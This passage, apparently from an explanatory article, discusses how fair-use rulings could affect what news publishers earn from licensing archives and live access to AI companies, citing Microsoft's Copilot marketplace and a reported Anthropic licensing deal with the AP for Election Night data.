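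If Judge Stein ruled that the training was not fair use, publishers could demand more for past copying. A small newspaper might still get little for a licence to train future models, because an AI company could leave the paper's archive out of the billions of documents it trains on with hardly any effect on the model.

Live access would keep more of its value under either ruling because, as the Justice Department noted, publishers could still charge for it. Microsoft says licensed articles improve Copilot's answers, but it has an interest in saying so because it is promoting a marketplace. If a court also allowed chatbots to copy any page they could reach, publishers would have to rely more on technical barriers to keep their articles worth paying for.

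In August 2026, media executives said Anthropic believed that fair use covered its use of publishers' work and that it had no plans for licences. It then signed its first paid licence with a news publisher, the AP, just before the November midterm elections, according to Ehsan, who cites a report by Adweek. The deal covered Election Night polling data, and the report does not mention the AP's archive. On the night, Claude gave users up-to-the-minute figures and credited the AP, although copyright law does not require credit for facts.
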